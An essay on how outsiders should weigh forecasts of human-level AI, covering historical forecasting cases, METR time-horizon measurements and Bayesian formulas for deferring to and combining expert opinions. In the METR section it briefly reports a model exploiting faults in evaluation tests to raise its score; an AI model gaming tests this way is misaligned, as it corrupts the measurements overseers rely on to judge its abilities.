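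Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have the same problem. Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years without reaching human level. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives the next attempt a 1 in (n + 2) chance of success after n failures. If each year is an attempt, the chance of success within the next two years is about 3%. But if the effort going into AI doubles every year, the next two years will bring three times as much effort as all the earlier years combined. If we then count small units of effort as the attempts, the same rule gives nearly 75%. I wouldn't trust either figure, because the first ignores the growth in effort and the second assumes that effort is all that matters. But an outsider who says that AGI has a low base rate is counting each year as one attempt, perhaps without noticing.

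### Nuclear power in 1933, the bomb in 1939

Surprising events seem predictable in hindsight, so a fair test has to use only what an outsider could have known at the time.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good experimental grounds. Physicists in his laboratory had split atomic nuclei by firing protons at them, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. An outsider couldn't have checked the physics, but they could have noticed that his argument was about methods already tried, and that no tested law ruled out a better one. Physicists had known for decades that nuclei contain enormous amounts of energy.

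The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of another method. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike further atoms, and the reaction would sustain itself. Nobody knew of an element that would do this, so an outsider in 1933 would still have been right to think atomic power unlikely within a few years. Rutherford had a fair argument that the existing method wouldn't produce atomic power, but a weak one that no method ever would.

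In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. By Leo Szilard's later account, Enrico Fermi thought there was only a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it, and that he would be alarmed if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying.

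Rabi objected to the word Fermi had used, not to the ten per cent. An outsider who heard "remote possibility" would probably have imagined something much smaller and stopped listening. By the spring, experiments in New York and Paris had detected the extra neutrons, and Fermi's team started the first artificial chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. This shows how quickly a dismissal can go out of date. Anyone still quoting Rutherford in February 1939 was relying on an argument made before the most important discovery. The later success doesn't prove, though, that Fermi's ten per cent was too low.

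### Famine in the 1970s

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Famines killed perhaps a few million people in that decade, around a hundredth of his prediction, while the world's population grew by several hundred million.

Many readers believed him, and famine was a familiar idea. India had suffered two severe droughts in the previous three years and depended on American grain. That familiarity made his false forecast easier to believe. People can also doubt a true forecast because the outcome it describes is unfamiliar.

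An outsider in 1968 had some better evidence. World food production had been growing slightly faster than population since the early 1950s. No recorded famine had killed hundreds of millions, and even the Chinese famine of 1959–61, whose scale few foreigners yet knew, killed tens of millions. In March 1968, shortly before the book came out, the head of the American aid agency publicly described record harvests in Asia from new varieties of wheat and rice as a "green revolution". An outsider couldn't have known that these harvests would keep growing, but had enough evidence to doubt that mass starvation was certain. That certainty was the boldest part of Ehrlich's claim and the easiest to check.

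### Deaths from COVID-19 in 2020

For the pandemic we don't have to rely on a few famous remarks. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, compared predictions that 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople made in April 2020, nearly all between the 7th and the 12th. The experts were statisticians, epidemiologists, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist. The table gives the median forecasts for the end of the year:

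| Forecast | Experts | Laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 |

(Only the number of deaths is a direct count. The other outcomes depend on a later estimate of how deadly the virus was.)

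The experts were closer on all four questions, and they still did better when Recchia and colleagues compared them only with the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test. The laypeople thought the disease was several times deadlier than it was but would infect far fewer people. Perhaps they could easily imagine a deadly illness but struggled with the arithmetic of contagion. Official figures would have helped them, since Britain had recorded about 10,000 hospital deaths by 12 April and was adding hundreds more each day. The total passed 20,000 on 25 April, and it took about two weeks to exceed the typical layperson's forecast for the whole year.

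So a layperson who cut the experts' 30,000 because it sounded exaggerated moved further from the truth. But the experts were also much too sure of themselves. Recchia and colleagues asked everyone for a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The actual number of deaths fell within 36% of the experts' ranges and 10% of the laypeople's.

This doesn't mean people should always expect worse than experts predict. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, researchers published seven "best case" forecasts, and four were higher than the final death toll. Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and the most careful forecasters may not have responded. In both epidemics the experts' ranges were too narrow, so an outsider has better reason to widen an expert's range than to shift it towards whatever feels normal.

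### Why famous cases are a biased sample

People who take AI risk seriously like to mention Rutherford, and skeptics like to mention Ehrlich. Both stories are true, but we can't use them to estimate how often experts' dismissals or warnings turn out to be wrong, because people remember the cases that make good stories.

Suppose that experts dismiss 1,000 ideas and 10 of them later work. Historians write about 8 of those 10, because these cases make the experts look foolish, and about 20 of the 990 that failed. Someone who reads all 28 stories will find that the experts were wrong in 29% of them, although they were wrong about only 1% of the ideas they dismissed. Warnings have a similar problem, and if people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, it can also look like a false alarm afterwards.

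The COVID-19 survey is better evidence, since the researchers collected the forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. However, they ran it because a pandemic was already under way, so we can use it to assess how well people judged the size of a disaster in progress, but not how often feared disasters happen.

### A trend that outsiders can check

For very early human-level AI, an outsider can replace some of the guesswork with measurements. The best-known are the time horizons that METR publishes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works like this:

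1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks it has to use estimates.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times, and a computer marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for humans.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

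A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It usually finishes much faster than a person would. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded figures:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
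| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the start date. The original study found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, it got a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, but only 89 days for the period since 2024.

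The highest values are the least reliable. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model can't do, and the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Starting from GPT-4's four minutes, a horizon of 12 hours implies a doubling every 4.7 months, while 5 hours implies 5.6 months and 66 hours implies 3.5. So the top value could be off by a factor of several, and the horizon would still have doubled at least about twice a year. An error that large matters much more for judging whether progress sped up in early 2026.

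On 8 May METR added a preview of Claude Mythos, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Choices in the analysis also matter more when few of the tasks are hard for the models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, though that is only about five weeks of progress at one doubling every four months. Cheating is a more awkward problem. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit faults in the tests.

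METR has since tried to measure harder work, and in November it published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on tasks a computer can mark was still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

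An outsider doesn't have to take the original series on trust, because METR publishes the data and code, and critics examine them. That is an advantage over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is heavily redacted.

### What longer time horizons imply

If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. If it doubles every seven months, it will get there in spring 2028. An outsider who thought rapid progress was only talk should take this seriously, because it undermines the belief that nothing much is changing, and that belief is often what makes early human-level AI seem absurd.

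But a model with a month-long horizon wouldn't be human-level AI. It would still fail half of month-long tasks. METR says its tasks are closer to what a new hire or freelancer gets than to the work of someone who knows the project, and that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Most jobs also involve working with other people.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the series about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human testers were a small and biased sample. The criticism of the testers is less serious than it seems. If they all took three times too long, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time wouldn't change. It would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. The criticism of the tasks is more serious,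 because progress on tidy tasks may not carry over to untidy ones.

Company data give some idea of the size of that gap. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas extrapolating from benchmarks gives figures 33 and 41 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If it stayed constant and also applied at 50% success, it would delay the month-long horizon in real work by two or three years, to between early 2029 and early 2031, but would not rule it out. If the gap is growing, as Naam argues, the delay would be longer.

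OpenAI's figures don't fit very well with slow progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so at that level of success, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Naam looks at 80% success, where improvement may well be slower. OpenAI also has an interest in these figures, and its researchers may have learned which tasks to give to an agent. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models.

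Time horizons help little in judging the risk of catastrophe, because they don't measure whether people can control a system. The cheating that METR found is slightly more relevant, since it shows a model breaking the rules of its task to get a better score. But exploiting a fault in a test is very far from causing a disaster, and nobody has a tested way to estimate the probability of disaster from how often models cheat.

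## Calculate how far one forecast should move you

Suppose Rosa, an outsider, looks at base rates and the trends she can check, and gives human-level AI by the end of 2028 a 0.1% chance. She then reads that Martin, an AI researcher, gives it 10%. She knows what he was asked, what he stands to gain and how well people like him have predicted AI so far. She could adopt his 10%, treat it as one piece of evidence among others, or ignore it until he explains it. Philosophers and critics of AI forecasting have defended all three responses.

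### Adopt it, weigh it or ignore it

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the most deferential answer. Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, that Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief should replace a layperson's own reasons on the question, rather than be weighed alongside them. Philosophers call this preemption. Rosa wouldn't have to forget her other reasons, but she would have to stop weighing them against Martin's view. Martin counts as an authority for her if she carefully judges that she will do better by believing what he believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski thinks even thermometers are authorities in this sense, and few people average a thermometer's reading with their own guess.

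The main argument for preemption comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz. If Martin is wrong less often than Rosa, and she only gives his opinion extra weight, she will sometimes overrule him, and in those cases she will be wrong at her own, higher rate. To match his record, she has to follow him every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

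Lackey (2017), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that this is an argument for following the authority, not for setting other reasons aside. Rosa would do just as well if she kept all her reasons and found that Martin's opinion always outweighed them. She would do better still if she followed him except when she knew he was wrong, and she needs her other reasons to know that. Zagzebski accepts that a patient can stop trusting a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, but Lackey asks how the patient could notice that the advice is absurd without comparing it with what she already knows about pills. In practice, if Rosa relies entirely on Martin and later loses faith in him, she may also have no other evidence, because she had no reason to collect any.

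In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption against the objection about absurd advice. He argues that laypeople shouldn't use their own reasons within the expert's subject, and that an expert's judgement can sound outrageous and still be true. A layperson can reject some outrageous judgements, but only on grounds from outside the subject. Rosa could therefore hold Martin's track record or his shares in an AI company against him, but not her feeling that human-level AI by 2028 is ridiculous. The rule is sensible for gut feelings, but it seems too strict for evidence such as METR's measurements, which Rosa can read as well as Martin can even though they belong to his subject.

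Preemption also works badly with probabilities. Martin gives the event a 10% chance, so he thinks it probably won't happen. Rosa thinks so too, so if she only had to share his belief, she could keep her 0.1%. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption does especially badly when the layperson and the authority lean the same way, as they do here. The natural fix is for Rosa to adopt Martin's probability. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, calls this a popular idea about how to respond to ideal experts. It is exactly right if Martin knows everything Rosa knows and more, reasons well and started from the same assumptions, because his 10% is then what she would believe if she had his evidence. Nobody has shown that forecasters of human-level AI meet these strict conditions.

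A listener can learn a great deal from a forecast without hearing the reasons for it, so Rosa would go too far the other way if she refused to move until Martin gave his. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position when they say that nobody should take a number about an alien landing seriously without seeing the evidence. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) imagines an urn with 25 white marbles and 25 black ones. Someone secretly marks one marble, puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random, and shows the jar to an expert called Ivy, who can't see the mark. If Ivy says there is a 70% chance that the marked marble is white, a listener knows, without any explanation from her, that she counted seven white marbles.

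Weatherson builds on Frank Jackson's view that testimony is evidence that the speaker has evidence. On that view, ignoring Martin completely means claiming that his figure has a Bayes factor of exactly 1, which is a strong claim about a stranger. It is still reasonable to ask for reasons, because Rosa doesn't know how Martin got his 10%, whereas Ivy's listener knows how she got her 70%. If Martin explains, Rosa can check whether his reasons are new to her.

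Lackey herself proposes treating experts as advisors. She compares them to expert witnesses at a trial, whose testimony the jurors weigh with everything else they have heard. This approach suits Rosa's position best, but Lackey doesn't say how much weight to give a probability.

### Ask what the forecaster believed before

Martin's 10% chance of human-level AI by 2028 could reflect strong evidence for it, no evidence, or moderate evidence against it, and Rosa can learn which by asking what he used to think. If he once said 0.1%, as she does now, his odds have gone from 1:999 to 1:9, so what he learned had a Bayes factor of 999/9, or 111. If he has always said 10%, he is reporting a starting assumption, and nothing he has learned since has moved him. If he used to say 30%, his evidence had a factor of about 0.26, which means it counted against early arrival.

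Weatherson gives a formula that takes this into account. If Rosa and Martin started from the same probability and then learned different things, her new odds should be her present odds times his, divided by the odds they both started from. (The things they learned have to be independent, in the sense that someone who knew whether human-level AI would arrive by 2028 couldn't use one person's evidence to predict the other's.) With Rosa now at 0.1% and Martin at 10%, the result depends entirely on where they started:

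| Where both started | Rosa's new credence |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.01% |

If they both started at 0.1%, Rosa has learned nothing and should adopt Martin's figure. If they both started at 10%, Martin has learned nothing and Rosa should keep her own figure. If they both started at 50%, each has found evidence against early arrival, so together they have more of it than either has alone.

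The last row multiplies the two people's odds, which is the simplest form of the rule that Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) recommend in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. It works well in an example they take from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident in a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague has independently reached 96% confidence in it. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less sure, which seems wrong, while multiplying the odds gives about 99.9%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains the method as a way of adding another person's unseen evidence to one's own. But the simple version treats any figure below 50% as evidence against the claim. Hardly anyone starts at 50% for an extreme possibility, so an outsider who used it on a forecast like Martin's would usually move in the wrong direction.

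Survey organisers seldom ask forecasters where they started, although they could easily ask, "What would you have said ten years ago, and what changed your mind?" The answers would need some care, because Martin may misremember his old view or may never have had one. The factor of 111 also measures how strongly he reacted to his evidence, which matches the strength of the evidence only if he judged it well.

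Changes between survey rounds give a rough substitute. The AI Impacts median for extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, which would imply a factor of 2.1 if the same people had changed their minds. Part of the rise may come from a change in who replied, so 2.1 is probably too high. Someone who had already taken the 5% into account should move only slightly in response to the newer result.

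### A formula for when the forecaster's history is unknown

Usually Rosa will know only that Martin said 10%. In principle she could still work out how likely he was to say that if early arrival is coming and how likely if it isn't, but people don't have such probabilities ready for strangers. The calculation also quickly becomes too large to manage. Easwaran and colleagues consider someone thinking about two propositions and two other people who state their credences in steps of a tenth. She would need a credence for each of more than 300,000 combinations.

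A cruder method needs only one judgement. Let *w* be the probability, once Rosa has heard the forecast, that it reflects evidence she lacks. Then:

**new credence = *w* × expert figure + (1 − *w*) × old credence**

If Martin's forecast does reflect such evidence, Rosa should believe 10%. If it doesn't, she has learned nothing and should stay at 0.1%. She doesn't know which is true, so she averages the two according to how likely she thinks each is. The last column shows the Bayes factor that would have moved her equally far:

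| *w* | Rosa's new credence | Equivalent Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore Martin) | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 50% | 5% | 53 |
| 100% (adopt his figure) | 10% | 111 |

Once *w* is well above 1%, Rosa's old credence hardly matters. With *w* at 10%, she ends up at 1.1% if she started at one in a thousand and at 1% if she started at one in a million. She should therefore spend her time thinking about *w* rather than arguing about whether her old credence should have been 0.1% or 0.01%.

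Reassuring forecasts have much less effect. If Rosa had started at 10% and Martin had said 0.1%, a *w* of 10% would bring her down only to 9%, and a *w* of 50% to about 5%. To get below 1%, she would have to be at least 91% sure that his forecast reflected evidence she lacked. This follows from her uncertainty and doesn't require a bias towards alarm. At a *w* of 50%, there is still an even chance that Martin knows nothing new and that her 10% was right, which is enough to keep her estimate from falling below 5%.

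The formula gives the right answer only under these assumptions:

- Martin either has better evidence or adds nothing. In reality he may have a little.
- If he has better evidence, he also knows everything relevant that Rosa knows and has judged it all well. Otherwise she would have to adjust his 10% for what he has missed.
- If he has no better evidence, his forecast isn't a reason to move in either direction.
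- Whether he has better evidence doesn't depend on whether human-level AI is coming by 2028.
- Rosa's old credence doesn't already take his forecast into account.

An average like this agrees with Bayes' theorem only in special circumstances. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) derives one such case, in which the person has specified in advance only the average figures she expects from the experts and wants a formula that meets a certain consistency condition. The weights in that case are fixed before any expert speaks, but Rosa's shouldn't be, because what Martin says can change her opinion of him.

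### Revise *w* after hearing the figure

If Martin had said he was certain, Rosa would probably have trusted him less. A figure of 10% can lower her trust too. Suppose that, before hearing it, she thought there was a 30% chance that a researcher like Martin had evidence she lacked. She also thinks that researchers with such evidence would say 10% only 5% of the time, while the others would say it 50% of the time, because 10% is a round number that sounds suitably cautious. She can then imagine 1,000 researchers:

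1. 300 of them have evidence she lacks, and 15 of these say 10%.
2. The other 700 have none, and 350 of these say 10%.
3. Of the 365 who say 10%, only 15 have the evidence, so *w* falls from 30% to about 4%.
4. Her new credence is 0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%.

If she had kept *w* at 30%, she would have ended up at about 3%, six times too high.

Some evidence suggests that people without special knowledge easily give figures like this when forecasting extinction. College graduates asked for a percentage gave a median of 5%.

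However, Rosa's numbers aren't quite consistent. She believes that researchers with better evidence give the right probability, so her own credence should equal the average of the figures she expects from them. If that average were higher, she would have reason to raise her credence before any of them spoke. But if 5% of them would say 10%, the average is at least 0.5% even if all the others would say zero, which is five times her credence of 0.1%.

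She can repair this by raising her old credence to 0.5%, in which case the formula gives about 0.9%. Or she can keep her 0.1% and accept that well-informed researchers would forecast 10% at most 1% of the time. Then *w* falls below 1%, and her new credence is about 0.2%. The example's answer of 0.5% is a reasonable middle value, but the answer could range from about 0.2% to 0.9%, depending on how firmly she holds her original view.

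### Don't count the same forecast twice

Suppose Rosa settles on a *w* of 10% and moves to 1.1%. The next day she reads about Martin's forecast in another newspaper and applies the formula again, which takes her to 2%. By the seventh article she is above 5%, although Martin has made only one forecast. She could easily do this without noticing, since each article may quote him differently or call him "a leading researcher" without naming him.

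The repetition is harder to notice when it comes through shared evidence. Suppose Rosa used to give early arrival a 0.01% chance and raised it to 0.1%, a Bayes factor of 10, after reading METR's time horizons. If Martin moved from 0.1% to 10%, and the time horizons were part of what persuaded him, his factor of 111 includes that 10. That leaves her a factor of about 11, which should move her to about 1.1%, not 10%. If the time horizons were all that persuaded him, he and Rosa disagree about how much the same evidence shows, and she has to decide who judged it better.

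Rosa could also count her disbelief twice. The previous calculation already reduces *w* because Martin's figure is surprising to someone whose own estimate is 0.1%, so she shouldn't then halve the result because 10% "still sounds crazy".

Rosa also shouldn't move when she hears an opinion she fully expected. Her credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she is at 1% and is 90% sure that researchers in the next survey will again say 10%. If they say much less, she will drop to 0.5%. Hearing 10% can then raise her only to about 1.06%, because 0.9 × 1.06% + 0.1 × 0.5% is about 1%.

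A predictable opinion can still be evidence. Rosa may expect researchers to say 10% because she thinks they have good evidence, in which case her 1% should already reflect that. Or she may think they would say 10% regardless of the evidence, in which case their saying it was never evidence. People who say "of course the AI people think that" often mean the second, but the remark is equally true if the researchers have good evidence. Rosa can check whether she has already counted their opinion by imagining that she had never heard what any researcher thinks about the question. If her credence would be no lower, she hasn't counted it yet.

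### Is a small *w* hard to defend?

A tempting argument is that Rosa can't keep *w* very low. A *w* of 1% means she is 99% sure that Martin's forecast reflects no evidence that she lacks. He works on AI every day and she doesn't, so it seems she can't be that sure. If she can't justify a *w* below 10%, she must give at least a 1% chance to anything a qualified expert gives a 10% chance.

This can't be right as a general rule. Suppose eleven researchers were each certain that human-level AI would first arrive in a different year. If Rosa used a *w* of 10% for each of them, she would have to give each of the eleven years at least a 10% chance, for a total of at least 110%. An expert could also raise everyone's credence just by making bolder claims.

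The argument confuses whether Martin knows things about AI that Rosa doesn't, which he almost certainly does, with whether that extra knowledge supports this particular figure. *w* is the probability of the second. A seismologist knows far more than most people about earthquakes but still can't say whether one will strike Tokyo next Tuesday. If she gave that a 10% chance, her general knowledge wouldn't be much reason to believe her.

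Still, Rosa needs a fairly strong opinion about researchers to get *w* down to 1%. If she started at 30%, she must think that researchers without better evidence are about 42 times as likely to say 10% as researchers with it. She can justify this ratio if her 0.1% is well founded, because well-informed researchers would then say 10% at most 1% of the time, and only 42% of the others would need to say it. But if her 0.1% was only a guess, the ratio is too, and she can't use a small *w* to defend the 0.1% because the small *w* depends on it.

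So a small *w* is easy to defend when someone gives a perpetual motion machine a 10% chance, because well-tested physics supports the listener's disbelief. Outsiders have nothing comparable against human-level AI within a few years. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, and people inside the companies see systems that outsiders don't. The laypeople in the COVID-19 survey were also far too sure of their estimates, so outsiders have some reason to doubt their own estimates when they feel very confident. I think an outsider would struggle to justify a *w* much below 10% for a careful forecaster of early arrival, and even 10% would put Rosa at about 1%.

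For catastrophe, a *w* of a few per cent is easier to defend, because nobody has shown skill at forecasting it and people without special knowledge give similar figures. But the outsider's starting point is also weaker there, as Freitas Groff's wide range of estimates shows. With a *w* of 3% and an expert figure of 10%, someone who starts at 0.1% should move to about 0.4%, and someone who starts at 1% should move to about 1.3%. Most of the difference between them comes from their starting points, and a single forecast of 10% does little to resolve it.

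## Combine forecasts that share sources or disagree

An outsider needs to know why experts agree before counting how many do. Suppose Rosa has read Martin's 10% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028, then learns that another researcher, Elena, also gives it 10%. If both used to say 0.1% and changed their minds for entirely separate reasons, someone who trusts them completely should give it about 92%. If Elena just copied Martin, the same person should stay at 10%.

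### What a second opinion adds

Goldman uses the guru's followers to show that agreement can be worthless, and he backs this up with a short proof. The Bayes factor for two people's agreement is the product of two numbers. One is the factor for Martin's opinion alone. The other is how many times more likely Elena is to agree with Martin when he is right than when he is wrong:

**P(Elena agrees, if Martin is right) ÷ P(Elena agrees, if Martin is wrong)**

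If Elena always copies Martin, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and her agreement adds nothing, even though she is exactly as reliable as he is. The ratio is also 1 if she copies him only 80% of the time, as long as it's 80% whether he is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement with a first could count as further evidence. She might have reached her view independently, like a second eyewitness to a crime. Or she might have listened to the first expert's reasons, looked for flaws he had missed, and found none. So experts who talk to each other can still add evidence, provided they would have noticed a mistake.

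*The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) similarly distinguishes accepting a claim because a colleague does from accepting it after examining her reasons. Wright adds that experts also need to differ in skills or knowledge, since ten identical experts who decide separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. He also finds a flaw in a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement is more reliable when experts are more independent. Dellsén assumes that a closely linked group and a more independent one are equally likely to agree on a true claim. But closely linked people agree more often in general, so under this assumption all their extra agreement must be on false claims. If we assumed instead that the two groups were equally likely to agree on a false claim, the result would reverse. An outsider therefore can't dismiss a group just because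 its members' opinions are linked. The weight of their agreement depends on Goldman's ratio, which compares how likely they are to agree when the claim is true with how likely they are to agree when it is false.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle can fail when people choose whom to follow. Suppose Rosa thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. She also thinks Martin is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. Hearing him endorse the claim raises her probability to 70%. Then she learns that Elena, who knows the field, has decided to believe whatever Martin says. If there was an 80% chance that Elena would do this for a good forecaster and a 40% chance for a poor one, Rosa should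 raise her probability to about 77%, even though Elena has never looked at the claim.

More followers who chose Martin separately would raise Rosa's estimate further, but never past 90%, because they can at most show that he is a good forecaster. So Goldman is right that a thousand followers provide much weaker evidence than a thousand separate investigations, but they can still add some evidence if they chose their leader well.

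Coady gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts, but he also uses economists' work on information cascades to show what is true in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people announce their opinions in turn, and each hears the earlier ones. Suppose that each person's private evidence points the right way two times in three, and the first two people both say "yes". If the third person's evidence points to "no", the first two people's evidence outweighs it, so she reasonably says "yes" as well, and everyone after her reasonably does the same. A hundred people may end up agreeing on the strength of two people's evidence, which supports only an 80% chance that they are right if "yes" and "no" were equally likely at the start.

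### How much shared evidence matters

Few real forecasters are either perfect copies or entirely independent. Martin and Elena each moved from 0.1% to 10%, so each has evidence with a Bayes factor of 111. If it is entirely separate, Rosa should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 111 twice, which gives about 12 to 1. If some of it is the same, she should count that part once. The table assumes that she trusts both of them fully:

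| Factor of the evidence they share | Factor of each one's own evidence | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing shared) | 111 | 92% |
| 10 | 11 | 55% |
| 37 | 3 | 25% |
| 111 (everything shared) | 1 | 10% |

This method comes from Easwaran and colleagues. Weatherson objects that an outsider usually can't identify the common part of the experts' evidence, because experts often share training that outsiders lack. He suggests guessing what fraction of their evidence is independent, then moving that fraction of the way from the answer for identical evidence to the answer for independent evidence. If Rosa guesses half, she gets 51%, about halfway between 10% and 92%. Weatherson tested this shortcut only on an example that starts from 50%, but its answer is sensible here too. It is close to the exact answer of 55% in the second row of the table, where about half of each person's evidence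 is shared (on a logarithmic scale).

An outsider who trusts the forecasters less has less at stake. Suppose Rosa thinks there is only a 10% chance that Martin's figure reflects evidence she lacks, and thinks the same of Elena, independently. There are three cases:

1. Both have such evidence (1% chance). She should believe 92%.
2. Exactly one does (18%). She should believe 10%.
3. Neither does (81%). She should stay at her old 0.1%.

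The average is about 2.8%. Martin alone brought Rosa's credence to 1.1%, and it would stay there if Elena had copied him. So Elena's agreement could more than double Rosa's credence but couldn't make human-level AI by 2028 likely.

The calculation for independent evidence quickly gives absurd results as the group grows. Three fully trusted researchers who had each moved from 0.1% to 10% would raise Rosa's probability above 99.9%. But AI researchers know roughly what their colleagues think, and many of them still give early arrival only about a 10% chance. They evidently don't treat their colleagues' opinions as separate pieces of strong evidence, and an outsider shouldn't either.

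### Three hundred forecasters can count as three

Outsiders also meet averages of many people's forecasts, and averages are useful because individual errors partly cancel out. How far they cancel depends on *r*, the correlation between the forecasters' errors. An *r* of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and an *r* of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The average of *n* equally skilled people is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

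**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each person's error has variance V, the average of *n* people's forecasts has error variance V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of *m* independent people's forecasts has error variance V/m. The effective number is the value of *m* that makes the two equal.

| Correlation of errors | 300 forecasters count as | 3,000 forecasters count as |
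|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With an *r* of 0.3, the effective number can't go above 3.3 however many people answer. Adding 2,700 similar forecasters to the first 300 makes almost no difference. But adding one equally skilled person whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises the effective number to about 4.3, if the average weights that person correctly. So a large survey shows accurately what researchers believe, but its size is little evidence that they are right.

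Nobody knows *r* for forecasts of human-level AI, because nobody can measure the errors until it arrives. In the 2022 XPT, experts and superforecasters both underestimated all four results on AI progress, which suggests that errors about AI are far from independent.

### What AI forecasters have in common

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent unless there is evidence against it, and there is plenty of evidence that AI forecasters are not independent.

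Many forecasts rely on METR's measurements. For example, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. An outsider who reads that report and then hears about the new forecast has mostly seen the same evidence twice.

Earlier forecasts relied heavily on "bio anchors", a framework in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with brains and other biological quantities. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to disclose when their forecasts depend on someone else's work. In one of its example statements, an imaginary person explains that they put their own numbers into Cotra's framework after half an hour's reflection and got a median of 2030. Without that explanation, a listener might think 2030 was a separate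 estimate. In October 2022, 91 users of two forums popular with people worried about AI said whose views on timelines they deferred to most. The most common answers were themselves and Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other name.

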